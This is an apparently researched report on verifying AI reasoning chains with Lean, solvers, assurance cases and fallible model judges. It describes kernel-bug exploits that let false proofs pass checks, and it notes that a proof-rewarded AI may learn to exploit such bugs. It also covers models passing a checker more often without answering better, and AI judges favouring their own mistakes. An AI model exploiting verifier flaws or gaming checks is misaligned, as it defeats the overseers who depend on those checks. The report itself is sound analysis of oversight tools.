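HERMES, the chain-of-states system and FaithSieve's fidelity test all rely on a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. FaithSieve's test accepted most of the unfaithful statements that experts found. Checking therefore depends on a fallible judge again, and a Lean proof can make a mistaken judgment look more certain than it is.

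The judge's task has become easier, though. You don't need to know any number theory to decide whether "if 4 divides n, then n is even" is a fair translation of "n is even, so 4 divides n". A second reader can also compare the two sentences, whereas a model's general impression that a step looks fine leaves little to inspect.

Retrying weakens the test. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one unfaithful translation in ten, and a translator that can't express a step correctly gets four independent attempts. The chance that the judge accepts at least one bad translation is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. LeanSide's translator also came to repair the students' matrices by retrying until something passed.

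Cornish and colleagues' method suggests a check that relies less on opinion. A checker could deliberately introduce an error into a step, translate both the original and the altered version, and try to prove both in Lean. If both proofs succeed, the translator is probably repairing errors, so the proof of the original is weak evidence that the original step was correct.

### One statement to get right

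Research mathematics is the best case for a proof assistant, because only one statement has to match what people mean. When a mathematician publishes a theorem with a Lean proof, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The kernel checks that the thousands of lemmas in the proof lead to that statement, however strange they are. To check a chain of thought, by contrast, we need a faithful translation of every step.

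In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard says the first question to ask about AI-written Lean code is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. He gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean lets people state false things.

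Nobody could prove a formal statement that is false, so that kind of mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised theorem is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, according to Buzzard, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code stated the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

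Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of the most intricate ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

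Taking a proof as evidence that the formal statement is right is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe. If the theorem says that a list of groups is complete, a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list incomplete and the statement false, so no proof would exist. This test would miss a definition so loose that it included every group, because the theorem would then be trivially true. The argument doesn't carry over to a chain of thought, where we don't know whether the step is correct and have to worry about a translator that always produces something provable.

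Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He wouldn't vouch for anything until he had compiled the proof himself on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

### When the kernel is wrong

Even a correct formal statement doesn't help if the kernel accepts a bad proof of it. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who explains that the proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false",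 from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

The bug also defeated Comparator, the main defence against dishonest proofs. The user puts the intended theorem in one file and the proof in another, and lists the axioms that the proof may use, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The theorem then can't be changed without the user noticing, and the proof can't use an axiom that isn't listed. But Comparator relies on a kernel to check the proof, and Lean's release notes (2026) confirm that the bug could get past Comparator.

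An independent kernel called nanoda, which Comparator can run as a second check, didn't have the same bug but had a different one, since fixed. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. Running two kernels is therefore much better than running one, but it doesn't guarantee protection against someone who studies both.

Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a claim by compiling a program and trusting its output. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a fake proof that uses it. Lean's list of the proof's axioms includes the three standard ones and a fourth that `native_decide` added, so checking the list reveals that the proof also depends on the compiler.

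These were deliberate attacks, and an ordinary mathematician is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. AI-written proofs need more caution, because a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof may learn to exploit bugs it finds.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, was a severe test of this. It came without an ordinary paper, and Alpöge said he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. The code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, too many for anyone to read. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it within days.

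The statement was the easier half to check. The hypothesis says that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Dropping the word "non-trivial" would make it false, since −2 is also a zero. Alpöge's final theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library, rather than his own version. People read the relevant Mathlib definitions and agreed that they express the classical hypothesis, with the trivial zeros excluded. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement and not a redefined copy. The volunteers also checked that the Mathlib files in his archive were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

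A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* recommends the same approach for challenge files in general, saying they should import nothing from outside Mathlib so that everyone has a clear target. Nobody then has to trust a definition supplied with the proof.

To check the proof itself, the volunteers compiled the whole archive twice, the second time on an isolated system, and got identical results. They found no `sorry`, no shortcut around the kernel, and no axioms beyond the standard three. Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted every part. Two of those four come with a formal argument that they can't accept a false proof, which directly addresses the kind of bug Kumar had found. In certifying the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly expressed "full confidence" in it.

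Alpöge also proved what he called the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of functions named after Dirichlet. Mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much broader families. The Lean theorems specify exactly which functions they cover, but someone who knows only the name may think he proved more than he did.

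## Unstated premises and conclusions that new facts can overturn

The people who checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could list every axiom it relied on. Arguments in ordinary language rarely come with such a list. For example, someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained overnight. This fails as a backward step because the lawn could be wet for another reason, so the subgoal "the lawn is wet" isn't sufficient for the goal "it rained overnight".

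The step "the lawn is wet, so it rained overnight" becomes valid if we add the premise "if the lawn is wet, it rained overnight", and any proof assistant will then accept it. The same method works for any premises P and conclusion C, because P and P → C together imply C. It even works for "the lawn is wet, so the bank is closed", once we add "if the lawn is wet, the bank is closed".

A more sensible premise doesn't solve the problem, because the replacement has to be at least as strong. If P and Q together imply C, then Q alone implies P → C. For example, "only rain ever wets this lawn" implies the premise about last night and is considerably stronger.

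Formal checking can therefore move all the doubt from the steps to the leaf claims. This helps if somebody examines the leaf claims, since anyone who reads "if the lawn is wet, it rained overnight" can see that a sprinkler might have wet it instead. But a checker that tests only the steps and accepts whatever premises they need will approve any argument.

### A checker that supplies the missing premises

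Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a checker that looks for unstated premises and shows them to the reader. It translates reasoning into first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", with arithmetic added. A solver called Z3 then tests which formulas follow from which. VeriCoT keeps a growing list of accepted formulas and treats each step of a chain as follows:

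1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable".
2. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT marks it "contradiction".
3. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas imply the step. If they do, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. If they do neither, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that contradict what it has already accepted. If the rest are enough to imply the step, it accepts them along with the step. Otherwise it marks the step "ungrounded".

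A language model can then check whether the document supports each premise taken from it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

In the paper's main example, a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
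|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies | None | |

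The premise about ages is good because it is general, so readers can check it against their own ages. "If Charlie was born in 2005, he is at most 18 in 2023" would also have made the step valid, but it only repeats the step.

If the chain had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", the premise about ages would neither imply nor contradict that false step, because a 14-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. Feng and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction. A contradiction would need a further premise, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Without it, VeriCoT would search for premises to support the false step. It could use "Charlie is at most 15" itself, since that contradicts nothing on the list and VeriCoT allows a premise that is identical to the step. Only the judging model could then stop it.

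Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and questions about tax law:

| | Logic | Biomedical | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate: chains in which VeriCoT accepted every step | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Precision: passing chains that had the right answer | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| All chains that had the right answer | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
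| Pass rate without added premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Precision here is the share of passing chains that reach the right answer, so a chain can count as a success even if VeriCoT accepted a bad premise along the way. Precision should also be compared with the share of right answers among all chains. On the logic puzzles, the figures imply that 94% of passing chains and 61% of failing chains had the right answer, so a pass was strong evidence that the answer was right. On the biomedical questions, the shares were 84% and about 80%, so the check barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

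The last row shows how much people and models leave unstated. Almost no chain passed using only its stated premises, so most of the chains that passed relied on premises that a model added afterwards.

The quality of those premises therefore matters. According to the judging model, the sources supported 87% to 96% of the premises taken from them, depending on the test. It rated 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable on the biomedical questions but only 84% on tax law, where an unstated assumption can easily conflict with a statute. It also rated about a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary.

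"Ungrounded" was the most common failure. When Feng and colleagues sent failed chains back to the model with an explanation of what was wrong, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. The share of right answers changed by less than two points on each test, and on the logic puzzles it fell. The model became better at writing reasoning that VeriCoT could verify, but hardly better at answering the questions. VeriCoT can prove that a chain's formulas follow from the premises, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the premises are true or that the formulas match the original text.

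### When more information means fewer conclusions

Suppose a later paragraph of the benefit rules excludes married children, and Charlie is married. The argument in the table is still valid, but its conclusion is false.

In formal logic, learning more never costs us a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If C follows from the premises Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any new premise h:

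if Γ ⊢ C, then Γ, h ⊢ C

Adding a premise to a valid argument can't make it invalid. An argument is valid when there is no possible case in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false, and a new premise can only rule cases out. Rocq relies on this whenever a user proves a lemma from a few assumptions and applies it where there are many more.

An inference is defeasible if it is reasonable now but further information can overturn it. If a ship left on time, we may reasonably expect its shipment in Oslo by Friday. News of a strike at the port overturns that conclusion, even though the ship did leave on time. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who has to decide on incomplete information and stay ready to change the decision.

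We can also describe the strike deductively. It makes the shipment step's unstated premise false, because the arrival time is no longer the departure time plus the length of the crossing. The logic stays monotonic, and we have only stopped believing a premise. Both descriptions lead us to expect the same thing on Friday, but a checker would have to record either a premise that nobody fully believes, under the deductive description, or a step that the kernel won't accept, under the defeasible one.

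Either way, checking a tree becomes harder, because approval of a defeasible step is valid only given what people knew at the time. In Rocq, different people can prove different branches and never have to look at them again. But in the shipment example, the person who phones Rotterdam about the departure may hear about the strike in Oslo, and then somebody has to reopen a step that a colleague already approved.

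VeriCoT does badly when a new fact overturns an earlier conclusion, because its result depends on the order in which it finds facts. Suppose it has already accepted that every child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, and that Charlie is such a child. "Charlie does not qualify, because he is married" then contradicts the statements it has accepted. VeriCoT would discard the new statement as a premise or mark it as an error, even though the older rule needs correcting.

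### Two kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock used the term "defeater" for information that overturns a defeasible inference, and he distinguished two kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case.

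If something looks red, we normally conclude that it is red. Learning that all the light in the room is red undercuts that conclusion without rebutting it, because red things look red in red light too. A chemist's report that the object is painted white would rebut it.

In the shipment example, a photograph of the empty warehouse on Friday night would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that the port log records planned departures instead of actual ones would undercut the claim that the ship left on Wednesday. News of the strike could be either kind of defeater. If the port is closed until Monday, we have a reason to think the goods will be late. If we know only that some dockers may walk out, we can no longer rely on adding two days to the departure, but the goods may still arrive on time.

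A checker should treat the two kinds differently. A rebutting defeater leaves evidence on both sides that somebody has to weigh. An undercutting defeater removes support for the claim without showing that it is false, so the claim is open again. Defeaters can also have defeaters. If the union calls off the strike on Thursday, we can go back to expecting the goods on Friday.

Three common forms of reasoning are defeasible, and each leaves a different premise unstated.

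**Induction** goes from observed cases to others, on the assumption that the others are similar. (Mathematical induction is deductive, despite its name.) The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40. A case from the Second World War shows how an undercutting defeater works. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that this reasoning was flawed because the figures came only from planes that had survived. Planes with heavy engine damage hadn't returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour on the engine, where the returning planes had fewer holes.

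**Analogy** extends a conclusion about one case to a similar one, assuming the two are alike in the ways that matter. Suppose a lawyer argues that an electric bicycle is a motor vehicle because a court has ruled that an electric scooter is one. A statute that exempts electric bicycles would rebut the argument. Finding that the court based its decision on the scooter's lack of pedals would undercut it.

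**Inference to the best explanation** goes from a fact to whatever would best explain it, as when we see a wet lawn and conclude that it rained. We can write this as a case split: the lawn is wet because of rain, a sprinkler or a burst pipe, and if we rule out the last two, it rained. Every step is then valid, but the list of cases has to be complete. We can prove completeness when we split whole numbers into odd and even, but not when we list explanations for a wet lawn.

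### Noticing a defeater and acting on it

If a checker relies on a language model to handle defeasible steps, the model has to notice defeaters and withdraw the conclusions they affect. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found that models may notice a defeater without withdrawing the conclusion. They gave nine models general rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and then added facts one at a time. After each fact, they asked whether a claim still held. In some tests, they also asked whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the claim.

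When a new fact defeated a claim that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly identified the fact as weakening the claim in 95.4% of cases but corrected its answer about the claim in only 20.3%. GPT-5.1 corrected its answer in just 3.5% of such cases.

Without reasoning at length, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its view than on facts that defeated it. Reasoning at length reduced the difference to less than one point. But GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so reasoning first doesn't reliably fix the problem.

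A model's ability to spot a defeater may depend heavily on what it was asked just before. Sadhu and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B recognised a weakening fact 97.0% of the time when they asked whether the claim held and then asked about the new fact's effect, but only 26.4% of the time when they reversed the order. This makes it less promising to use a model only to notice defeaters and have a program withdraw the conclusions.

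Newer models do better, but their performance varies by task. Deveci and colleagues wrote 1,440 formal problems with arguments, counterarguments and rules about which ones prevail, and used a program to check the answers. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of them. They didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. On problems that asked where the support for a claim failed and which defeaters were responsible, Gemini's answers were completely correct only 57.5% of the time. Its average score for partly correct answers on those problems was 93.6 out of 100, so when it made a mistake, it usually still got most of the answer right.

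Training a small model on such problems raised its success rate on new ones from 20.4% to 53.3%. But on a separate test in ordinary language, the model still almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it.

### Listing the exceptions

One repair is to write the exceptions into the rule. "A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies" becomes "a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies unless they are married". Proving that Charlie qualifies by backward search then requires three subgoals: he is under 21, he lives with a parent, and he isn't married. The step from these subgoals to the conclusion is valid, and learning that Charlie is married now refutes a subgoal instead of overturning a finished argument.

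*LOGicalThought* (2025) prompts a model to rewrite statements in the form "RULE unless EXCEPTION" and to treat a statement as contradicted if the evidence shows that the exception holds. This is correct only if the exception makes the conclusion false. In the benefit example, the exception might only stop this rule from applying, and a married child might still qualify under another rule.

Listing exceptions works best where somebody has already written them down, as in a statute or a contract. The shipment has no such list, so we could add subgoals for no strike, no storm and no engine failure, and a customs officer could still impound the goods. Each new subgoal also needs evidence, and it is often harder to show that something won't happen than that it will. Eventually we stop listing exceptions and write "and nothing else delays the shipment", which makes the step valid only because it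 restates the added premise.

### Assuming that what we can't derive is false

Another repair is to assume that any claim we can't derive from our facts and rules is false. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it spares us from proving that each exception is absent. We make it when a departure board lists no three o'clock flight to Oslo and we conclude that there isn't one. For the shipment, we would check the strike notices and, if we found none for Oslo, conclude that there is no strike there.

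This kind of reasoning isn't monotonic, because one new notice can overturn the conclusion. It therefore doesn't fit a proof assistant such as Lean, where we can conclude that a claim is false only by proving its negation. In Lean, as in LAMBADA, failing to find a proof doesn't show whether the claim is true or false.

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) apply both conventions to logic puzzles made up of facts, rules and questions. A program marks a claim "true" if it can derive the claim and "false" if it can't. They translated 187 questions into Lean and tried to prove every "true" claim and disprove every "false" one.

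| Version of the puzzle | "True" claims proved | "False" claims disproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Unneeded rule removed | 42 of 42 | None in the sample |
| Essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| Total | 104 of 105 | 30 of 82 |

Lean and the program agreed almost perfectly about what followed from the premises. The row for essential rules shows where their conventions differ. Suppose the premises are that Anne is kind and that kind people are happy. Then "Anne is happy" is true. If we delete the rule about kind people, the program marks the claim "false", but Lean can't disprove it, because Anne may be happy for some other reason.

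The row for contradictory facts is misleading for a different reason. In Lean's logic, contradictory premises imply everything, so all 30 claims should be both provable and disprovable. The figure of 18 reflects how the automatic translation constructed its proofs.

Bao and colleagues suggest two solutions. One adds an axiom to Lean that makes underivable claims false. The other, which they use, has Lean check the "true" claims and leaves the "false" ones to the original program.

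With the axiom, Lean could prove that there is no strike in Oslo, but the proof would depend on the list of strike notices being complete. That is still an added premise, but it is more useful than "nothing else delays the shipment" because we can find out who keeps the list, how often they update it and whether they have missed strikes before.

### How safety engineers record their doubts

Engineers face the same problem when they argue that a reactor or an aircraft is safe, because they can't prove that nothing else will go wrong. In many industries they write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the practice now extends to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments about security and other critical properties.

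Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a strict version called Assurance 2.0. Its arguments look much like the goal trees in this report, with a main claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. Most steps also have a side-claim, which states why the subclaims are enough. A step is correct if

(side-claim ∧ subclaims) → parent claim

Suppose engineers reduce "the system is safe" to one subclaim for each hazard. The side-claim is that they have found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. It has the same logical role as the added premise about the wet lawn, but engineers have to support it. Although they can't prove that no hazard is missing, they can show that competent people looked for hazards using a well-accepted method.

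Bloomfield and Rushby insist on deductive steps because a gap in the argument may hide a flaw in the system. They write that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or some subclaims are missing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, allows non-deductive steps only when absolutely necessary. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to mark these steps and take special care with them.

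Pollock's position is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's than it looks. He seems to take the opposite view in a 1987 abstract listed on PhilArchive, where he describes the idea that good reasoning has to be deductively valid as "thoroughly discredited". But his point was that people can be justified in a conclusion that their premises don't guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to state more premises, and they accept that those premises will be plausible rather than certain. For a checker, their approach has the practical advantage that each doubt becomes a sentence somebody can investigate.

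In an assurance case, doubts are recorded as defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The claim that the light is OK has three subclaims, which are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim that nothing else needs checking.

A reviewer objects that the light may work now and fail next week, and attaches this objection to the side-claim as a defeater. The software then treats the side-claim as unsupported, along with the main claim, which depends on it. The engineers answer part of the objection by showing that the bulb is a long-life LED, but they haven't shown that the switch and the wiring will last, so the main claim stays open. They then rewrite the case to cover both whether the light works now and whether it will keep working.

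The engineers must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why the risk is tolerable. They can keep refuted defeaters in the file so later reviewers with the same worry can see the answer.

Bloomfield and colleagues considered using a non-monotonic logic and decided against it. Such logics let people draw conclusions while exceptions and contradictions are still present. Engineers shouldn't put a system into service while an objection to it is unresolved, so they need to know which parts of the argument are still in dispute rather than what to conclude in the meantime.

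People are starting to apply the method to advanced AI systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters drawn from a review of an earlier case and from brainstorming. Some of these defeaters remain open.

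The same records would work for a chain of thought. In the shipment example, the side-claim would be that nothing except the crossing delays the goods, and a second model could look for defeaters. The checker's verdict would then be "open, because of a possible strike" or "closed, with the risk of bad weather accepted", which gives the user more information than "valid" or "invalid".

The weak point is the search for defeaters. An engineering team may spend months on it. Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for stopping is that no credible new information would change the decision, which is very demanding and a matter of judgement. For an answer that a model wrote in a minute, the search will usually be brief, so a step with no recorded defeater may be sound or may not have been checked very hard.

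### Goals without an agreed test

So far, everyone has agreed on what counts as achieving the goal. For example, the shipment either is in Oslo by Friday or it isn't. Milner's theory depends on this agreement, because a step is valid only if achieving its subgoals achieves the goal.

Suppose instead that someone asks a model to design a pleasant kitchen, and the model splits the goal into good light, enough storage and room for two people to cook. Even if a builder satisfies all three subgoals and no strike or storm intervenes, one owner may dislike the kitchen and another may love it. No fact about the kitchen would show which owner is right, or whether the three subgoals were sufficient.

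Advice raises the same difficulty. A model might recommend a new job because it pays £5,000 more and adds only 20 minutes each way to the commute. Two of the user's friends may accept both figures but disagree about the recommendation because one cares more about free time. Adding the premise that the extra £5,000 is worth the longer commute would make the step valid. But only the user can say whether she accepts that premise, and she may change her mind after a month.

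Deveci and colleagues point out that many real problems lack the fixed specification or stable criteria that mathematics and programming have. Gheorghiu and Pym likewise limit their theory of backward reasoning to systems with formally specified rules.

People usually replace the vague goal with a specific one. The kitchen's owner and the designer agree on a budget, a minimum area of worktop and a place for the table. A checker can then test every later step, including whether the worktop fits. It can't test the first step, from "a pleasant kitchen" to the list, so the owner has to approve the list herself, preferably before anyone acts on it. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who made the same point about software: we can prove that a program meets its specification, but whether the specification describes anything useful "is not susceptible to mathematical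 argument".

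## How doubt adds up over many steps

People can agree on what would achieve a goal and still be unsure whether they have achieved it. For example, a port log is usually right about when a ship left, but clerks make mistakes. If every step in a finished tree is valid and every leaf claim is certain, the root is certain, by the induction argument for Milner's tactics. When the leaf claims are only probable, some of their doubt carries over to the root, and a long chain has many steps that could add doubt.

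### A limit on the doubt

Let u(X), the improbability of a claim X, be the probability that X is false. In a valid argument with premises P₁ to Pₙ and conclusion C,

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first proving this result, in 1966. The philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises on it.

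Because the argument is valid, at least one premise is false whenever C is false, so u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' improbabilities, because the sum includes every case in which a premise is false and counts a case twice if two premises are false in it.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the last step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches have to overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 are both true with probability at least 0.7.

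In a tree of goals, the premises are the leaf claims and the obligations of the steps. If there are 20 premises, each with probability 0.99, their improbabilities add up to 0.20, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.80. If each premise has probability 0.95, the improbabilities add up to 1, and the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.

A lottery shows that the formula can't do better without more information. Suppose there are 20 tickets and exactly one will win. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has probability 0.95. Together the 20 claims imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

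The probability that all the premises hold therefore depends heavily on whether they are independent. If 20 claims with probability 0.95 are independent, all of them hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. If they all come from one port log that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, all of them hold with probability 0.95. The conclusion may be more probable than the premises are together, because it can be true even if a premise is false.

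Redundant evidence helps make a conclusion more secure. Suppose the crossing time is 95% certain, and a port log and a customs stamp each show, with 90% certainty, that the ship left by Wednesday. Adding all three improbabilities limits the conclusion's improbability to 0.25. But the argument needs only one of the two documents, so a refined version of Adams's result gives each half weight, which lowers the limit to 0.15. Someone with time for one more check may gain more by finding a second source for a weak leaf claim than by rechecking a strong one.

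### The preface paradox

An author checks every statement in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book is bound to contain mistakes. Both seem reasonable, but her beliefs can't all be true.

Edgington argues that this puzzle is serious for people who treat belief as all or nothing. They will want to say that anyone who believes p and believes q may also believe "p and q". By applying that rule repeatedly, the author would come to believe that her book has no errors. The conflict disappears if belief comes in degrees. If the book has 500 statements, each with probability 0.99, we should expect about five to be false. If the errors are independent, the chance that there are none is below 1%.

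A reader who approves a chain of thought one step at a time is in the same position as the author. Each approval may be justified even if approving the whole chain isn't. Recording each step as "valid" or "invalid" hides this problem, because it rounds a probability of 0.99 up to 1.

Proof assistants can handle long proofs because the kernel leaves so little doubt about each step. If each of the roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's certified Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had even a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong, we would expect about eight to be wrong. Doubt also adds up when every step needs its own translation. At FaithSieve's rate of about 89% faithful translations, all 20 translations in a chain would be faithful only about 10% of the time if errors were independent.

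### A checker that makes mistakes

Even an unreliable checker can reduce the doubt. Suppose a chain has 20 independent steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being right. Without a check, about 67% of such chains (0.98²⁰) are right throughout. Now suppose a checker judges each step independently, accepts 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, and passes a chain only if it accepts all 20 steps. About 96% of the chains it passes are right throughout.

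A step is right and accepted with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. Therefore:

- share of chains that pass = (0.931 + 0.002)²⁰ ≈ 0.25
- share of passing chains that are right throughout = (0.931 / 0.933)²⁰ ≈ 0.96

Out of 1,000 chains, about 668 are sound and 332 contain a mistake. The checker passes about 239 of the sound chains and about 10 of the flawed ones. It rejects the other 429 or so sound chains because it has 20 chances to raise a false alarm on each. More than half of the chains it rejects are sound, so a rejection is a reason to recheck a chain but doesn't refute it.

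Results from a real system fall in a similar range. *Theoria* (2026) describes a checker for informal reasoning that certified answers to 105 of 185 hard questions (57%) from mathematics, science and the humanities. On strict grading, 96 of the 105 certified answers were right (91%), though some of those 96 may have come from faulty chains of reasoning.

### Mistakes that writer and checker share

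The calculation assumed that the checker catches 90% of wrong steps, whatever caused them. But a model that mistakenly infers x = 3 from x² = 9 may approve that step when it checks its own work.

Suppose half of the wrong steps come from misconceptions that the checker shares, and it accepts these 95% of the time, the same rate as for right steps. It still catches 90% of the other wrong steps. Then 30% of chains pass, and only 80% of those are right throughout. If the checker shares all of the writer's misconceptions, it still looks strict because it rejects most chains, but only 67% of the chains that pass are right throughout, the same as with no check.

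Models seem to favour their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written it, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its mistakes are.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than we might hope, because models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to judging an obligation in prose. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

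k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

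As a writer improves, it makes fewer errors, but a checker may miss a larger share of them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that when they go wrong, weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to catch.

### How often checkers go wrong

The first large tests of step checking used fairly easy material. *ProcessBench* (2024) tested whether checkers could find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a faulty step in the easiest problem set and 51.8% in the hardest.

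*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which required a proof, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was unjustified or relied on an earlier mistake. One specialised checker, a process reward model, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*.

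GPT-5 was the best of the 29 checkers, with an average of 86.5% across right and wrong steps. Weak checkers failed because they accepted nearly every step. In one case, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the checker accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues' averages let us work out separate acceptance rates for two of the checkers. We can then put these rates into the 20-step calculation:

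| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Chains that pass | Passing chains that are right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Imaginary checker | 95% | 10% | 25% | 96% |
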